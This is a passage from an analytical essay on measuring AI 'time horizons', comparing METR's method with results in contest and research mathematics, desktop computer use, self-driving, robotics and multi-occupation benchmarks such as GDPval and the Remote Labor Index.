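| Fastest 20 | 18 hours | 8.4 hours | 9.2 hours |
| Fastest 50 | 107 hours | 38 hours | 45 hours |

GPT-5.4's horizon is 40 times longer in the last row than in the first, and Opus and Gemini swap order. The typical human time grows only about 12-fold. The horizon grows more because it depends on the hardest problems, where the gap between fast and slow solvers is widest. The horizons in the last row are probably too long, because that row counts the time since publication as work, even for someone who first opened the problem two days later. However, some of the fastest solvers may have used AI, which would make the human times too short.

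The AIME horizon depends just as heavily on the choice of reference person. METR divides the exam's three hours so that the first question gets about five minutes and the last gets 24. But its reference contestant has a 10% chance of getting the last question right, so correcting for failures raises the 24 minutes to four hours. For a contestant who gets it right half the time, the question would count as 48 minutes.

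Without this correction, no AIME question would be longer than about 24 minutes, so a 50-minute horizon would exceed the length of every question on the exam. METR left its software times uncorrected, so part of the apparent strength in mathematics comes from this difference in how task times were calculated. The correction is defensible, because a problem that nine in ten capable people fail is harder than its time limit implies, but it should be applied to both domains or to neither.

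The times for MATH probably err in the other direction, because they are Thomas Kwa's own. He took the AIME four times in high school and qualified for the next stage three times, so most adults would need far longer. The GPQA times come from experts in each question's subject. A chemist would be much slower on a physics question, so a horizon based on the chemist's time would be longer.

### What makes these problems suit AI

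The human times can't explain the whole lead over computer use. A contest problem contains everything needed to solve it, whereas people who already know a company's code have a large advantage when working on it. This difference probably explains much of why AI does better at mathematics than at ordinary jobs. In October 2026, OpenAI released AI solutions to hundreds of open mathematical problems, but that same month its agents finished fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks its own researchers gave them. The mathematical results came from an unreleased model, which may have been stronger than those agents. Missing context explains much less about differences from METR's suite, because METR also chose tasks that need little background.

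In mathematics on paper, a model can also abandon a wrong line of algebra without lasting damage, whereas a wrong command may delete a file that it needs later. Yet horizons in 2025 were similar in mathematics and on METR's tasks, where agents act on files over many steps. Errors accumulate in mathematics too. Holmes and Schmitt found that success on Project Euler fell roughly exponentially with the time a problem takes humans, and GPT-5.4's success rate halved with about every four additional hours.

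Feedback seems to lengthen horizons when mistakes do no harm. Project Euler agents that could try several answers, and learn whether each was right, had longer horizons than the plain models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 34 minutes to 86. Other details of the setup also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback.

A program can check an AIME answer, which is a whole number from 0 to 999, so similar problems are ideal for reinforcement learning. First Proof (2026), which tests AI on unpublished research problems and has experts grade the proofs, provides good evidence that such training matters. In its October round, GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten problems, but reviewers found adequate citations in only four of its ten solutions. ProofCouncil, a system built on Astra, solved nine, but a third of its responses got negative average scores for exposition. The models were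 better at getting correct results, which are easier to check and train for, than at explaining them or crediting earlier work.

Checkable answers aren't essential, though. OpenAI's Olympiad team used general-purpose reinforcement learning on hard-to-verify tasks instead of formal proof-checking, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. Three former medalists graded the model's written proofs. If the same training works for other written arguments, mathematics may keep less of its lead than the link with automatic scoring suggests.

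A model may remember facts that a human would spend hours searching for. Suppose a scientist needs 100 minutes to answer a question and spends 80 of those finding the relevant result. A model that remembers the result only has to do the remaining 20 minutes of work, but gets credit for all 100. This probably matters more for GPQA, whose questions span several sciences, than for school contests, which Epoch AI found to need moderate knowledge and high diligence.

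*AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (Ding, 2026) compared AI and human accounts of 11 problems in research mathematics and found that the AI accounts concentrated on closing problems and recombining known ideas. Broad recall would help with both. Models may not even need to look up papers. In an earlier test on conjectures about integer sequences, giving an agent a large collection of mathematics papers made no difference to its success rate, perhaps because the models already knew the methods or because they used the papers badly.

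Finally, a mathematician's work consists mostly of reasoning, and a model can write reasoning out at great length. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that AI's effort would grow faster than human time as problems got harder, because people are better at pruning a search. Holmes and Schmitt tested this by fitting

AI effort = a × (human time)^b

with effort measured as the amount of text generated per correct answer. Gowers's proposal predicts a b above 1. They found a b below 1 for 20 of 25 systems. GPT-5.4's was 0.64, so doubling the human time raised its effort by only 56%. The calculation leaves out problems that a model failed more than half the time, so it describes the cost of success on manageable problems. It may also reflect fast programming more than good mathematics. Holmes and Schmitt imagine a person who spends 30 minutes thinking and two hours writing code, next to a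 model that takes 45 minutes to think and 15 to write the code. The model finishes first although it is slower at the mathematics.

Nobody has run an experiment that separates these causes. The two with the best support are that the problems are self-contained and that models are trained on checkable answers. Both also apply to METR's suite, which would explain why horizons in mathematics and software were so close in 2025.

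### Chess engines and their decades

Chess has the same features in an extreme form. The board shows everything a player needs to know, the rules determine who won, and a program can practice against itself without limit. Ho relays Tamay Besiroglu's estimate that an analysis like METR's would have put the horizons of early-1990s chess engines at hours or days, and would put those of modern engines at decades. Yet those engines couldn't have done an hour of office work. Some researchers had regarded chess as a good proxy for general intelligence, and Ho asks whether focusing on closed software tasks repeats their mistake.

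The numbers are speculative because Besiroglu had to assume how playing strength depends on thinking time, and nobody has measured how well a person plays with ten years to consider a move. If people stop improving after a few days of thought, no amount of time would let them match a modern engine, and the engine's horizon would have no upper limit.

The comparison with chess is still too pessimistic for today's models. A chess engine can only play chess, whereas the models that solve contest problems also write software, and the two skills have improved together. Long horizons in mathematics are therefore some evidence of ability in programming, but much weaker evidence of ability in work that shares few of mathematics' advantages, such as managing people.

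### Problems that nobody had solved

In 2026 AI moved from contest problems to famous open ones. On May 20 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's 1946 claim about how many pairs of points in a finite set in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. On July 19 the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when polynomial maps can be reversed, and said he had found it using Claude Fable 5. Four months later he announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 prediction about the distribution of prime numbers, also found with Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and that independent mathematicians verified it the day after the announcement.

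No human had succeeded at these tasks, so neither of METR's rules can be used to estimate how long they take a human. The original rule averages the time taken by successful attempts, and the rule used for the AIME divides the total hours people spent by the number of successes, which is zero here. The age of a problem isn't a good substitute. The Riemann hypothesis was open for 167 years, but no one person worked on it for that long, and at times many people worked on it at once. Adding up all their hours would give only a lower bound, because they hadn't finished.

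A problem's age is an even worse guide to its difficulty when the problem is obscure. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, writes that many of the ones AI solved had been forgotten until the site popularized them, and needed only simple changes to well-known techniques. An expert might have solved some of them in a week. Bloom makes an exception for the unit distance conjecture and two others, which had been the subject of numerous papers.

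Another option is to time an expert on a problem whose solution exists but is unpublished. First Proof uses such problems, and in October it limited them to those with human proofs of at most 12 pages. But a short proof can take a long time to find. At least two of the problems in the first round had been open for years before their authors solved them, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026).

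*AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026), an essay by a mathematician, calls research mathematics "one of the slowest of all human processes" and treats human time as a critical measure of difficulty. But AI solved several research mathematics problems before it had mastered office tasks that take a person an afternoon, which suggests that human time does not measure difficulty equally well in every field.

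Human time doesn't seem to predict which open problems are harder for AI either. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 of the hardest and most interesting conjectures on Bloom's site before running any model on them. To resolve one, a model had to prove or disprove it in Lean. In one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300, GPT-6 Astra resolved two and four other models resolved none. With further attempts and larger budgets, Astra resolved five. It disproved one in all six attempts, each in under 20 hours, and another in two of four attempts. The latter dates from 1931 and is probably Erdős's oldest open problem. On 56 of the others, Astra failed in all 172 attempts. People had resolved none of the 68, so nobody could have used the human record to predict which five Astra would resolve.

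### Counting only the successes

The famous results are also a selected sample. Adamczewski and Bloom call such results a numerator without a denominator, and quote Terence Tao's observation in a 2026 lecture that "successes are announced and failures are not". When OpenAI announced ten major results in August, its researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, according to thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. A horizon based only on solved problems would have no upper limit, because the success rate on them is 100% by definition.

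In October, OpenAI published papers on 372 open problems out of about 4,000 that it had given to an internal model. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of the problems it tried, and that an earlier OpenAI announcement had a success rate of 45%. The rate evidently depends on which problems are included.

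To see how much the failures matter, suppose that each of the 4,000 problems would take one expert a year, or 2,000 hours, which is an invented figure. With a β of 0.6, a 6% success rate implies a horizon of about 80 hours. Under the same assumptions, Astra's two successes out of 68 imply about 35 hours. If each problem would take ten years, both horizons would be ten times longer. With the one-year figure, the successes alone would suggest that AI can do a year's work reliably, but the full record is consistent with a horizon of one or two working weeks.

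Some of the problems were also solved by people and AI working together. For the Riemann proof, Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting toward one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late on, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). METR's measure counts only what an agent does alone, so this proof wouldn't count as a success.

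Fixed lists of problems can track progress without data on how long people take to solve them. ProofCouncil's score on First Proof rose from seven out of ten in the June round to nine in the October round, though each round had new problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 Erdős conjectures by October 29. All 68 had been open in August. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release. The count has its own bias, since anyone can keep trying at any cost and report only a success, but the list of problems can't be changed to suit the results.

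## Why were computer use, driving and robotics behind, and are they catching up?

In METR's 2025 study, the horizon for computer use was only a minute or two, far shorter than the one for programming. Agents have since overtaken people on desktop tasks of that length. The computer-use horizon grew about tenfold in a year, but the software horizon grew about as fast, so computer use is still roughly as far behind. There is much less data on driving and robotics. Driving was improving slowly from a higher level, and the robotics results can't yet be compared with human performance.

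### Two-minute tasks

OSWorld tests agents on a real desktop with ordinary software, such as an office suite, an image editor and an email program. Tasks rarely involve more than two applications, and each takes an agent about 30 steps. WebArena tests agents on reproducible versions of everyday websites.

People sometimes fail these tasks, even though they are short. *OS-Omni* (2026) cites human success rates of 72% on OSWorld and 88% on WebArena. METR divided the OSWorld times by the human success rate to allow for failures, which raises the median from 112 seconds to 155. This lengthens the horizon by 38%, which is small compared with a gap of 40 to 100 times.

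Poor aim with the mouse may not be the main reason for the gap, although it was the obvious explanation. OSWorld examined 550 failed runs and found misplaced clicks in more than 75% of them, often after the agent had written down a sensible plan. If clicking were the main problem, better software for locating buttons might have closed most of the gap quickly. But the misplaced clicks didn't necessarily cause the failures, and METR points out that agents did about as badly on WebArena, where they receive the page's underlying text and structure and don't have to work from an image.

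Later results also suggest that clicking was only part of the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol missed 23% of the targets on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding the right control in a screenshot, while GPT-6 Astra missed 7%. Performance on long desktop tasks improved much less, with the average share of points rising from 66% to 73%.

### Past the human success rate

According to Future Humanism (2026), GPT-5.4 had reached 75% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld, by March 2026. Less than a year earlier, the best OSWorld scores were a little over 40%. In June, R&D World (2026) listed scores of 79% for GPT-5.5 and 83% for Claude Opus 4.8. By August, the official results in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) included 86% for Claude Fable 5 and 90% for the best agent system, which combines a model with other software.

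OSWorld measured the human rate of 72% on the original tasks, and people would presumably also score higher on the corrected ones. GPT-5.4's three-point lead could therefore disappear if people were tested on the corrected tasks. Fable 5's 14-point lead is much harder to explain that way, so the best agents are probably now more reliable than the people OSWorld tested.

But this comparison only covers tasks of about two minutes, so it doesn't show that agents can do a morning of office work.

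### Does longer office work reopen the gap?

The median task in *OSWorld 2.0* takes a skilled person about 48 times as long as the median task in the original *OSWorld*. One task is to claim expenses for a conference trip. The agent has to read the reimbursement policy for account codes, find receipts in an inbox, check them against bank records and look up the traveler's employee number in an old claim. One agent took 493 steps, submitted the claim and earned 76% of the points. It got some of the daily allowances wrong and left a few images out of the attachments, so an accounts department might well have sent the claim back.

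That run fails under the benchmark's strict measure, which requires an agent to pass every check in a task. Tasks have 27 checks on average. When the benchmark came out in June, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks by this measure, although it earned 54.8% of the points. At the time, the same model completed 83% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified.

METR's curve roughly predicts both of these results from a single time horizon, even though they look contradictory. The table uses an assumed β of 0.6 and a time of 112 seconds for every OSWorld task. It places the *OSWorld 2.0* tasks near the middle of the five bands of human completion time that the researchers used.

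| Model | Score on OSWorld-Verified | Horizon it implies | Tasks fully completed in *OSWorld 2.0* | Horizon it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 8 minutes | 13.0% | 8 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4% | 12 minutes | 20.6% | 15 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | 15 minutes | 36.1% | 41 minutes |

The first two models have almost the same horizon on both tests. An agent with a horizon of around ten minutes should do well on two-minute tasks and badly on 96-minute ones. The gap had therefore not closed before the longer tasks were introduced, but the short tasks had become too easy to show it.

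This agreement also provides a little evidence about β for computer use, which METR had to assume for lack of data. With a β of 1.2, GPT-5.5's two horizons would be 4 and 19 minutes, so a value near 0.6 fits much better. Within *OSWorld 2.0*, though, GPT-5.5's success rate falls unevenly as tasks get longer. It completed 24% of tasks under 45 minutes, 17% of those lasting 90 to 137 minutes, and none of those over 163 minutes. Each band has only 17 to 25 tasks, and the task times are ranges that two annotators chose.

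Fable 5's two horizons differ, probably in part because of how Anthropic ran the longer test. Steel, which tracks results on the benchmark, says that Anthropic modified the tasks and the grading for the run in which Claude Fable 5.1 completed 41.7% of them. The figure for Fable 5 comes from the same set of results, which Vellum reproduces. In that set, Fable 5 earned seven percentage points more of the available credit than in Anthropic's earlier figures, and Claude Opus 5 earned five points more. In its own run of Opus 5, Snorkel AI, which helped create the benchmark, found that the model completed 31.4% of the tasks, for a horizon of about half an hour.

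### The same growth rate, the same distance behind

By the same calculation, the best computer-use horizon was about 75 seconds in May 2025 and 12 to 15 minutes in June 2026. It doubled every 3.6 to 4 months, about the same as METR's latest figure for software.

The gap between software and computer-use horizons hardly changed. In spring 2025, o3's software horizon of 110 minutes was nearly 90 times as long as the best computer-use horizon. Extending Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour software horizon from February to June 2026 at tenfold a year gives about 26 hours, which is 100 to 130 times as long as Opus 4.8's computer-use horizon. The 12-hour figure is uncertain enough that the gap could have halved or doubled. Later results don't show it closing either. The software horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra, a working week, is about 75 times as long as Opus 5's half-hour on computer use and about 44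 times as long as the 55 minutes implied by Fable 5.1's 41.7%. These ratios are all close to the range that METR found in 2025.

AI has caught up with people on short computer-use tasks, but its computer use still lags behind its software work. The two domains are the best available example of parallel growth. However, most of the growth in computer use was between 2 and 30 minutes, so it may represent only a modest gain in ability if longer desktop tasks in that range aren't much harder, as in METR's suite. Requiring every check to pass may also be stricter than METR's standard for software, which would explain part of the remaining gap.

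### Using a computer by writing code

The growth rates may match because agents increasingly operate desktops through programming. Code, direct edits to files and calls to programs' internal interfaces made up 78% of GPT-5.5's activity in *OSWorld 2.0*. In a task involving Chrome's dinosaur game, which tests reaction speed, GPT-5.5 passed by writing a script that read the pixels and pressed the keys, so it didn't have to react in time itself.

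The same habit causes failures when a file has to keep a particular form. In a purchasing task, GPT-5.5 edited the data inside a spreadsheet file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. Claude Opus 4.7, which split its activity evenly between code and the visible interface, kept the spreadsheet intact but missed one approval. Scripts also won't help much with software that can only be used through the screen. Computer use may therefore be less independent of software engineering than it looks, which would make the shared growth rate weaker evidence about domains where programming doesn't help.

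The researchers attribute most failures on long tasks to poor tracking of information. Agents lost constraints from the instructions, overlooked messages that arrived while they were working, and guessed when they should have asked the user. They spent less than 7% of their activity on recovering from and repairing errors. METR counts many of these difficulties as messiness, and its own tasks contain few of them. But the evidence about changing conditions is mixed. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each completed three of the ten tasks in which new messages arrive partway through, which is higher than their overall rates. Ten tasks are too few to show that such changes are harmless, but the result doesn't suggest that changing conditions are the main obstacle.

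Agents are already faster than people on this work. The median task takes a person 1.6 hours. In a simulation on the tasks that need no internet access, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI. Agents haven't always been cheaper, though. An American on average pay earns about $54 in 1.6 hours, while Opus 4.8's runs cost an average of $72, or about $350 for each task it fully completed. A later system from Simular AI, another of the benchmark's creators, cost $15.70 per task and completed 28%, or about $56 per completed task, according to Steel. That figure leaves out the cost of having someone work out which 28% of the tasks the system completed.

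AI companies are now training directly for this kind of work. OpenAI's *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (2026) describes a partnership with a contracting-software company to turn its customers' workflows into training tasks. If that succeeds, AI could improve faster at contracting than at office work that nobody has turned into training tasks, and a benchmark built around contracts would overstate progress on that other work.

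### How a car gets a horizon

A car doesn't attempt a list of timed tasks, so METR had to find its horizon differently. It treated an hour of driving without a disengagement (a point at which the human driver takes over) as success at an hour-long task. If disengagements occur at a constant rate, with an average of k hours between them, the chance of driving for t hours without one is

p = exp(−t / k)

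Setting p to one half gives t = k × ln 2, so the horizon is about 69% of the average time between disengagements. METR assumes that half the miles are driven in cities at 30 miles per hour and half on highways at 60. A hypothetical car that travels 300 miles between disengagements would take 7.5 hours to cover that distance, so its horizon would be 5.2 hours.

This method has an advantage over the one for computer use, because it doesn't rely on anyone's estimate of how long a task takes. But a 50% horizon is a poor guide to whether a car can operate without a driver. For 99.99% of half-hour trips to pass without a disengagement, the average time between disengagements would have to be 5,000 hours, or about 670 times as long as in the example. An increase that large would take nearly 16 years at the rate METR found for Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, a doubling every 20 months, or about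 three years with a doubling every four months.

Tesla's figures come from a website that combines owners' surveys with data from two tracking apps. METR dropped software versions with few recorded miles, but it couldn't control where owners used the system. Owners may switch it on only where they expect it to work well, which would make the estimated horizon too long. If they always do so to the same extent, the estimated growth rate is still right. But owners who come to trust the software may try it on harder roads, which would hide some of the improvement. They may also stop making precautionary takeovers, which would make the improvement look larger than it was.

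The lack of Waymo data matters more than these biases. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo doesn't publish the data needed to calculate a horizon. Since 2017 it has claimed thousands of miles between interventions, and METR is unsure how to interpret that claim. At face value, even 1,000 miles between interventions at city speed implies a horizon of 23 hours. In 2019, GPT-2 had a software horizon of two seconds. If Waymo's claim is even roughly right, driving started with a far longer horizon than software and was behind only in growth rate.

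Driving may improve slowly because serious failures become rare long before a car is safe enough. To see ten failures, a developer needs 75 hours of driving if one occurs every 7.5 hours, but 50,000 hours if one occurs every 5,000 hours. Simulation can supply some of those hours, though only for situations the simulator reproduces well. Developers of a programming agent, by contrast, can run thousands of copies on new problems overnight.

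### Robots without a human yardstick

RLBench, METR's only robotics benchmark, provides even less information about the level of the time horizon. METR took the human times from demonstrations of 18 tasks, and a demonstration's length depends on how fast the robot moves as well as how hard the task is. The horizon also depends on an assumed β. Its trend showed no clear slowdown, but its level is a weak basis for comparing a robot with a warehouse worker.

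General-purpose models improved quickly at robotics in the autumn of 2026. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a November survey by Grid Robotics, reports that within weeks of GPT-6 Astra's release, such models matched or beat specialized robot-control programs on many benchmarks. In one early evaluation, Astra did so without training on the tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also reports substantial progress on robotics evaluations.

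In the systems the survey describes, the general model interprets the request, chooses a skill such as grasping, and checks the result, but it usually doesn't control each movement. A separate controller keeps the robot stable. If the grasping program returns success but a camera shows the cup still on the shelf, the model can look from another angle and try again. General reasoning may therefore greatly improve a robot without making its hands more dexterous.

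These results can't be converted into a horizon because they compare AI systems with earlier robot programs, which may have been much slower or clumsier than people. They are also hard to compare with each other. Evaluations of Astra on the RoboDojo benchmark differed in what task knowledge they supplied and how many actions they allowed. In another system, adding a memory of earlier attempts raised performance substantially, although the underlying models stayed the same. The survey proposes grading robots by responsibility instead of time. The levels run from a single movement to a complete task, then a series of coordinated tasks, and finally a standing role such as making breakfast every day.

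### Which conditions does physical work lack?

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* lists four constraints that make physical work harder than digital work: limited time to react, mechanical limits, unpredictable changes in the environment, and irreversible consequences. METR's software tasks are mostly free of these constraints.

Computer use falls in between. Pop-ups can move and new messages can arrive before the agent acts. Some mistakes are also permanent, such as publishing a password along with a company's code, which *OSWorld 2.0* checks for. Driving has all of these problems constantly, at speeds where a late reaction may kill someone. Household robots usually move more slowly, but they have to grip objects of unfamiliar weight and shape, and they can't undo damage such as a broken glass.

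The constraints probably explain differences in level better than differences in growth. Computer use is subject to three of them to some extent, yet its horizon grew as fast as software's. Growth may depend more on how easily a system can practice. A developer can copy a virtual desktop a thousand times and reset it after every mistake, but can't do the same with a street or a kitchen. That would explain why computer use kept pace and driving didn't, although two domains can't establish the cause. Tesla's software was also specialized, and METR's data on it end in 2025, before general-purpose models began to do well in robotics.

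If weak reasoning held robots back, their time horizons could now grow at roughly the software rate for a while. Once the remaining failures come from grip, speed or rare accidents, better reasoning would help less, and progress might slow to a rate closer to that for driving. Researchers would need to test robots repeatedly on the same physical tasks, and time people on them too, to tell which is happening.

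## What happens when the tasks are taken from many occupations?

Three groups of researchers have tested GPT-5 and other models on work from many occupations, and their results differ widely. On GDPval, whose tasks come from 44 occupations, professionals rated GPT-5's work at least as good as another professional's 39% of the time. On the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects, evaluators thought a client would accept 1.7% of its work. In the third study, workers judged that the leading models of mid-2025, including GPT-5, did about 70% of 90-minute written tasks well enough for someone to use the result unedited. On METR's suite, GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours.

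This disagreement comes mostly from what the researchers asked for and what they counted as success, and much less from the occupations.

### GDPval and the meaning of a win rate

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector they picked the occupations with the highest total pay, skipping any in which less than 60% of the tasks were digital. They hired professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a written request, a finished product made by a professional, and often reference files. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a price quote for a possible client. Each task went through an average of five reviews.

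The self-reported times for these tasks are imprecise. For the 220 public tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues give an average of 6.7 hours in their cost analysis and 9.5 hours in their summary statistics.

To score a model, other professionals in the same occupation compare its work with the human's without knowing which is which. A comparison takes them more than an hour on average. The blinding isn't perfect, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. In the first results, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, which won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons, while the older GPT-4o managed about 12%. By February 2026 the top score was 74%, for GPT-5.2 Pro, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

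These percentages are win rates, though people often mistake them for the share of tasks that a model can do. Two equally good professionals would each beat the other half the time, so a model that finished every task as well as a professional would score only about 50%. Ties raise that figure. GPT-5.2 tied in 21% of its comparisons, so equal quality would have given it about 60%, but it scored 71%.

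A model's work can also be usable even when it loses a comparison. Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to grade the GPT-5 work that had lost. Most often, they judged it acceptable but weaker than the human's. In 23% of cases they preferred GPT-5's version, and in 29% they called it bad or catastrophic. Since GPT-5 lost 61% of its comparisons, about 18% of all its work was unfit for use. GPT-5 therefore scores 39% if success means not losing to the human, and about 82% if it means producing usable work.

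Even the higher figure doesn't mean that GPT-5 saves 82% of the labor, because someone has to find the bad work. A professional needed 404 minutes on average to do one of these tasks and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. Suppose the professional tries GPT-5 once and redoes the task whenever the model's version is worse than a human's:

expected time = model's time + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

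That makes the professional only 1.12 times as fast, although GPT-5 took less than five minutes. With a 74% win rate and the same review time, the professional would be about 1.8 times as fast. The calculation somewhat understates the speedup because it assumes that the professional discards every acceptable but weaker attempt. It also leaves out the harm done when the professional's review misses a catastrophic error. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing work as catastrophic, a category that includes giving a wrong diagnosis and recommending fraud.

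### Would a client accept it?

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues built the *Remote Labor Index* (2025) from work that freelancers had already done. They recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and paid an average of $41 for each old project, including the brief, input files and finished product. After adding some projects from other sources and removing unsuitable ones, they had 240. The projects took freelancers a median of 11.5 hours (mean 29) and cost a median of $200 (mean $633). One client wanted a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, and another wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone.

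Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. Mazeika and colleagues had tried a checklist for each project, but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards.

The evaluators agreed with each other 94% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable. Nearly all the work failed, so evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of it would have agreed just as often. The researchers' own checks are better evidence. They rechecked every acceptance, and when they graded a sample of 50 projects themselves, they found no good work that the evaluators had rejected.

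The best of the first six agents, a commercial product called Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. These were mostly cheap projects, together worth 1.2% of the total price. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the AI work, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. Some videos were far too short, such as eight seconds long when the client had requested eight minutes.

Scores have since risen quickly. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported success rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5's score was first reported as 16.1%. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects.

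The models also had a much better setup than the first agents. Some of the first agents had an hour per project, and the average attempt cost $2.34. The new models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent criticized each product as a demanding client would, and the agent that made it revised it until the critic was satisfied or the budget ran out.

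The published results don't show how much of the rise came from the setup and how much from the models. Brand and Burnham note that Claude Opus 4.5 had already benefited from longer time limits and more software, and it scored only about 4%. So those two changes are unlikely to explain most of the rise, but the critic and the larger budgets may explain much of it.

### Thousands of written tasks

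Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) drew the broadest sample in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They started with the 18,786 tasks in O*NET and kept the 11,768 on which, according to GPT-4, a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of each task, in about 150 words or fewer. One example, which takes a person five minutes, is to write three separate bills for a restaurant table after the payment system fails, with a happy-hour discount, a gift card and different taxes on food and alcohol. In another, which takes about a week, a training specialist designs a nine-month program for future supervisors.

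The researchers had 41 models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, answer in no more than 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the relevant occupation then rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that an AI had written them. A score of 7 meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits, 8 that it matched an average worker's, and 9 that it was better. The raters also estimated how long each task would take a person. By July 2026 they had given 60,845 ratings, covering 6,648 of the O*NET tasks.

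Across all models, 60% of the answers scored at least 7, 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. On tasks that take people an hour and a half, the share of usable answers from the leading models rose from about 60% in spring 2024 to just over 70% in summer 2025. Mertens and colleagues project rates of 88 to 97% on most of these tasks by 2030. They call this an upper bound because they assume progress will continue at its recent pace, but their data don't include models from late 2025 or 2026.

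Making a task ten times longer lowered the chance of a usable answer by only about seven percentage points. Mertens and colleagues call this pattern a "rising tide", in which models improve gradually on tasks of every length, and contrast it with the "crashing waves" they see in METR's data. In that data, success falls more steeply as tasks get longer, so an improving model goes quickly from failing at tasks of a given length to succeeding at them.

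They suggest that the contrast arises because METR's tasks are mostly technical problems with definite answers, while theirs are open-ended and come from many fields. Their results for separate occupations indicate that field alone probably doesn't explain the contrast.

The design of the test is a more likely cause of the steep decline than the field. If the field were the cause, success on the computer and mathematical tasks should also have fallen steeply as tasks got longer, but it fell about as gently as it did on average.

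Because answers are limited to 700 words, raters may judge only part of the work included in a task's reported time. A training specialist who spends a week on a program for supervisors, for example, probably uses much of it to interview managers, check costs and persuade people, but the rating would cover only a short written plan. Mertens and colleagues argue that a word limit should lower ratings most on the longest tasks and so make the decline steeper. That is true if raters mark an answer down for being brief, but not if they adjust their expectations to its length.

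Errors in the estimated times would also flatten the curve, but the researchers calculate that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference from METR's results. They consider errors that large implausible.

### What a weak link does to a horizon

Mertens and colleagues measure length sensitivity per tenfold increase in time. Converted to METR's units, their β is about 0.08 per doubling, far below both the 0.6 of METR's suite and METR's cutoff of 0.25. (Mertens and colleagues get only 0.33 from METR's data, probably because they fit one curve to weak and strong models together.)

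The curve they fitted to the leading models shows what goes wrong:

| | Spring 2024 | Summer 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable answers on 90-minute tasks | 60% | 71% |
| 80% horizon | 3 seconds | 2.6 minutes |
| 50% horizon | 30 hours | about 1,400 hours |

On this curve, the leading models of summer 2025 had a 50% horizon of about 1,400 hours, or eight months of full-time work, which is about 600 times GPT-5's horizon on METR's suite. Their 80% horizon was under three minutes. Neither figure describes the models usefully, because almost none of the tasks are close to 1,400 hours long, and the success rate changes so slowly with task length that a small error in the rate changes either horizon enormously.

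The horizon's growth rate is just as misleading. On the written tasks, the 50% horizon doubled every 2.7 months, compared with about every four months in METR's measurements at the time. But the odds of success on a task of any given length rose only 1.5-fold a year, whereas they would rise sixfold if the horizon doubled every four months with a β of 0.6. Mertens and colleagues recognize the problem and prefer to report the change in success rates.

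On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer, and it declined to calculate a time horizon. METR's method for benchmarks with only an overall score would still have produced one. With a β of 0.6, the method converts Fable 5's overall success rate of 15.8% into a 50% time horizon of about an hour, which implies success on 28% of three-hour projects and 3% of 48-hour ones. With 240 projects, evaluators could have missed a gentle decline, but probably not such a steep one.

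The Center for AI Safety explains this by saying that projects differ in too many ways besides length. A skilled professional can transcribe music quickly, but the models still fail at it, even though they can finish in minutes some digital art or code that would take a person hours. GDPval is the exception among the three, with win rates that were highest on tasks of under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. Even in GDPval, the task length at which a model wins half its comparisons would show where its work is as good as a professional's, and the model might complete far longer tasks to a usable standard.

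### Why the results differ so much

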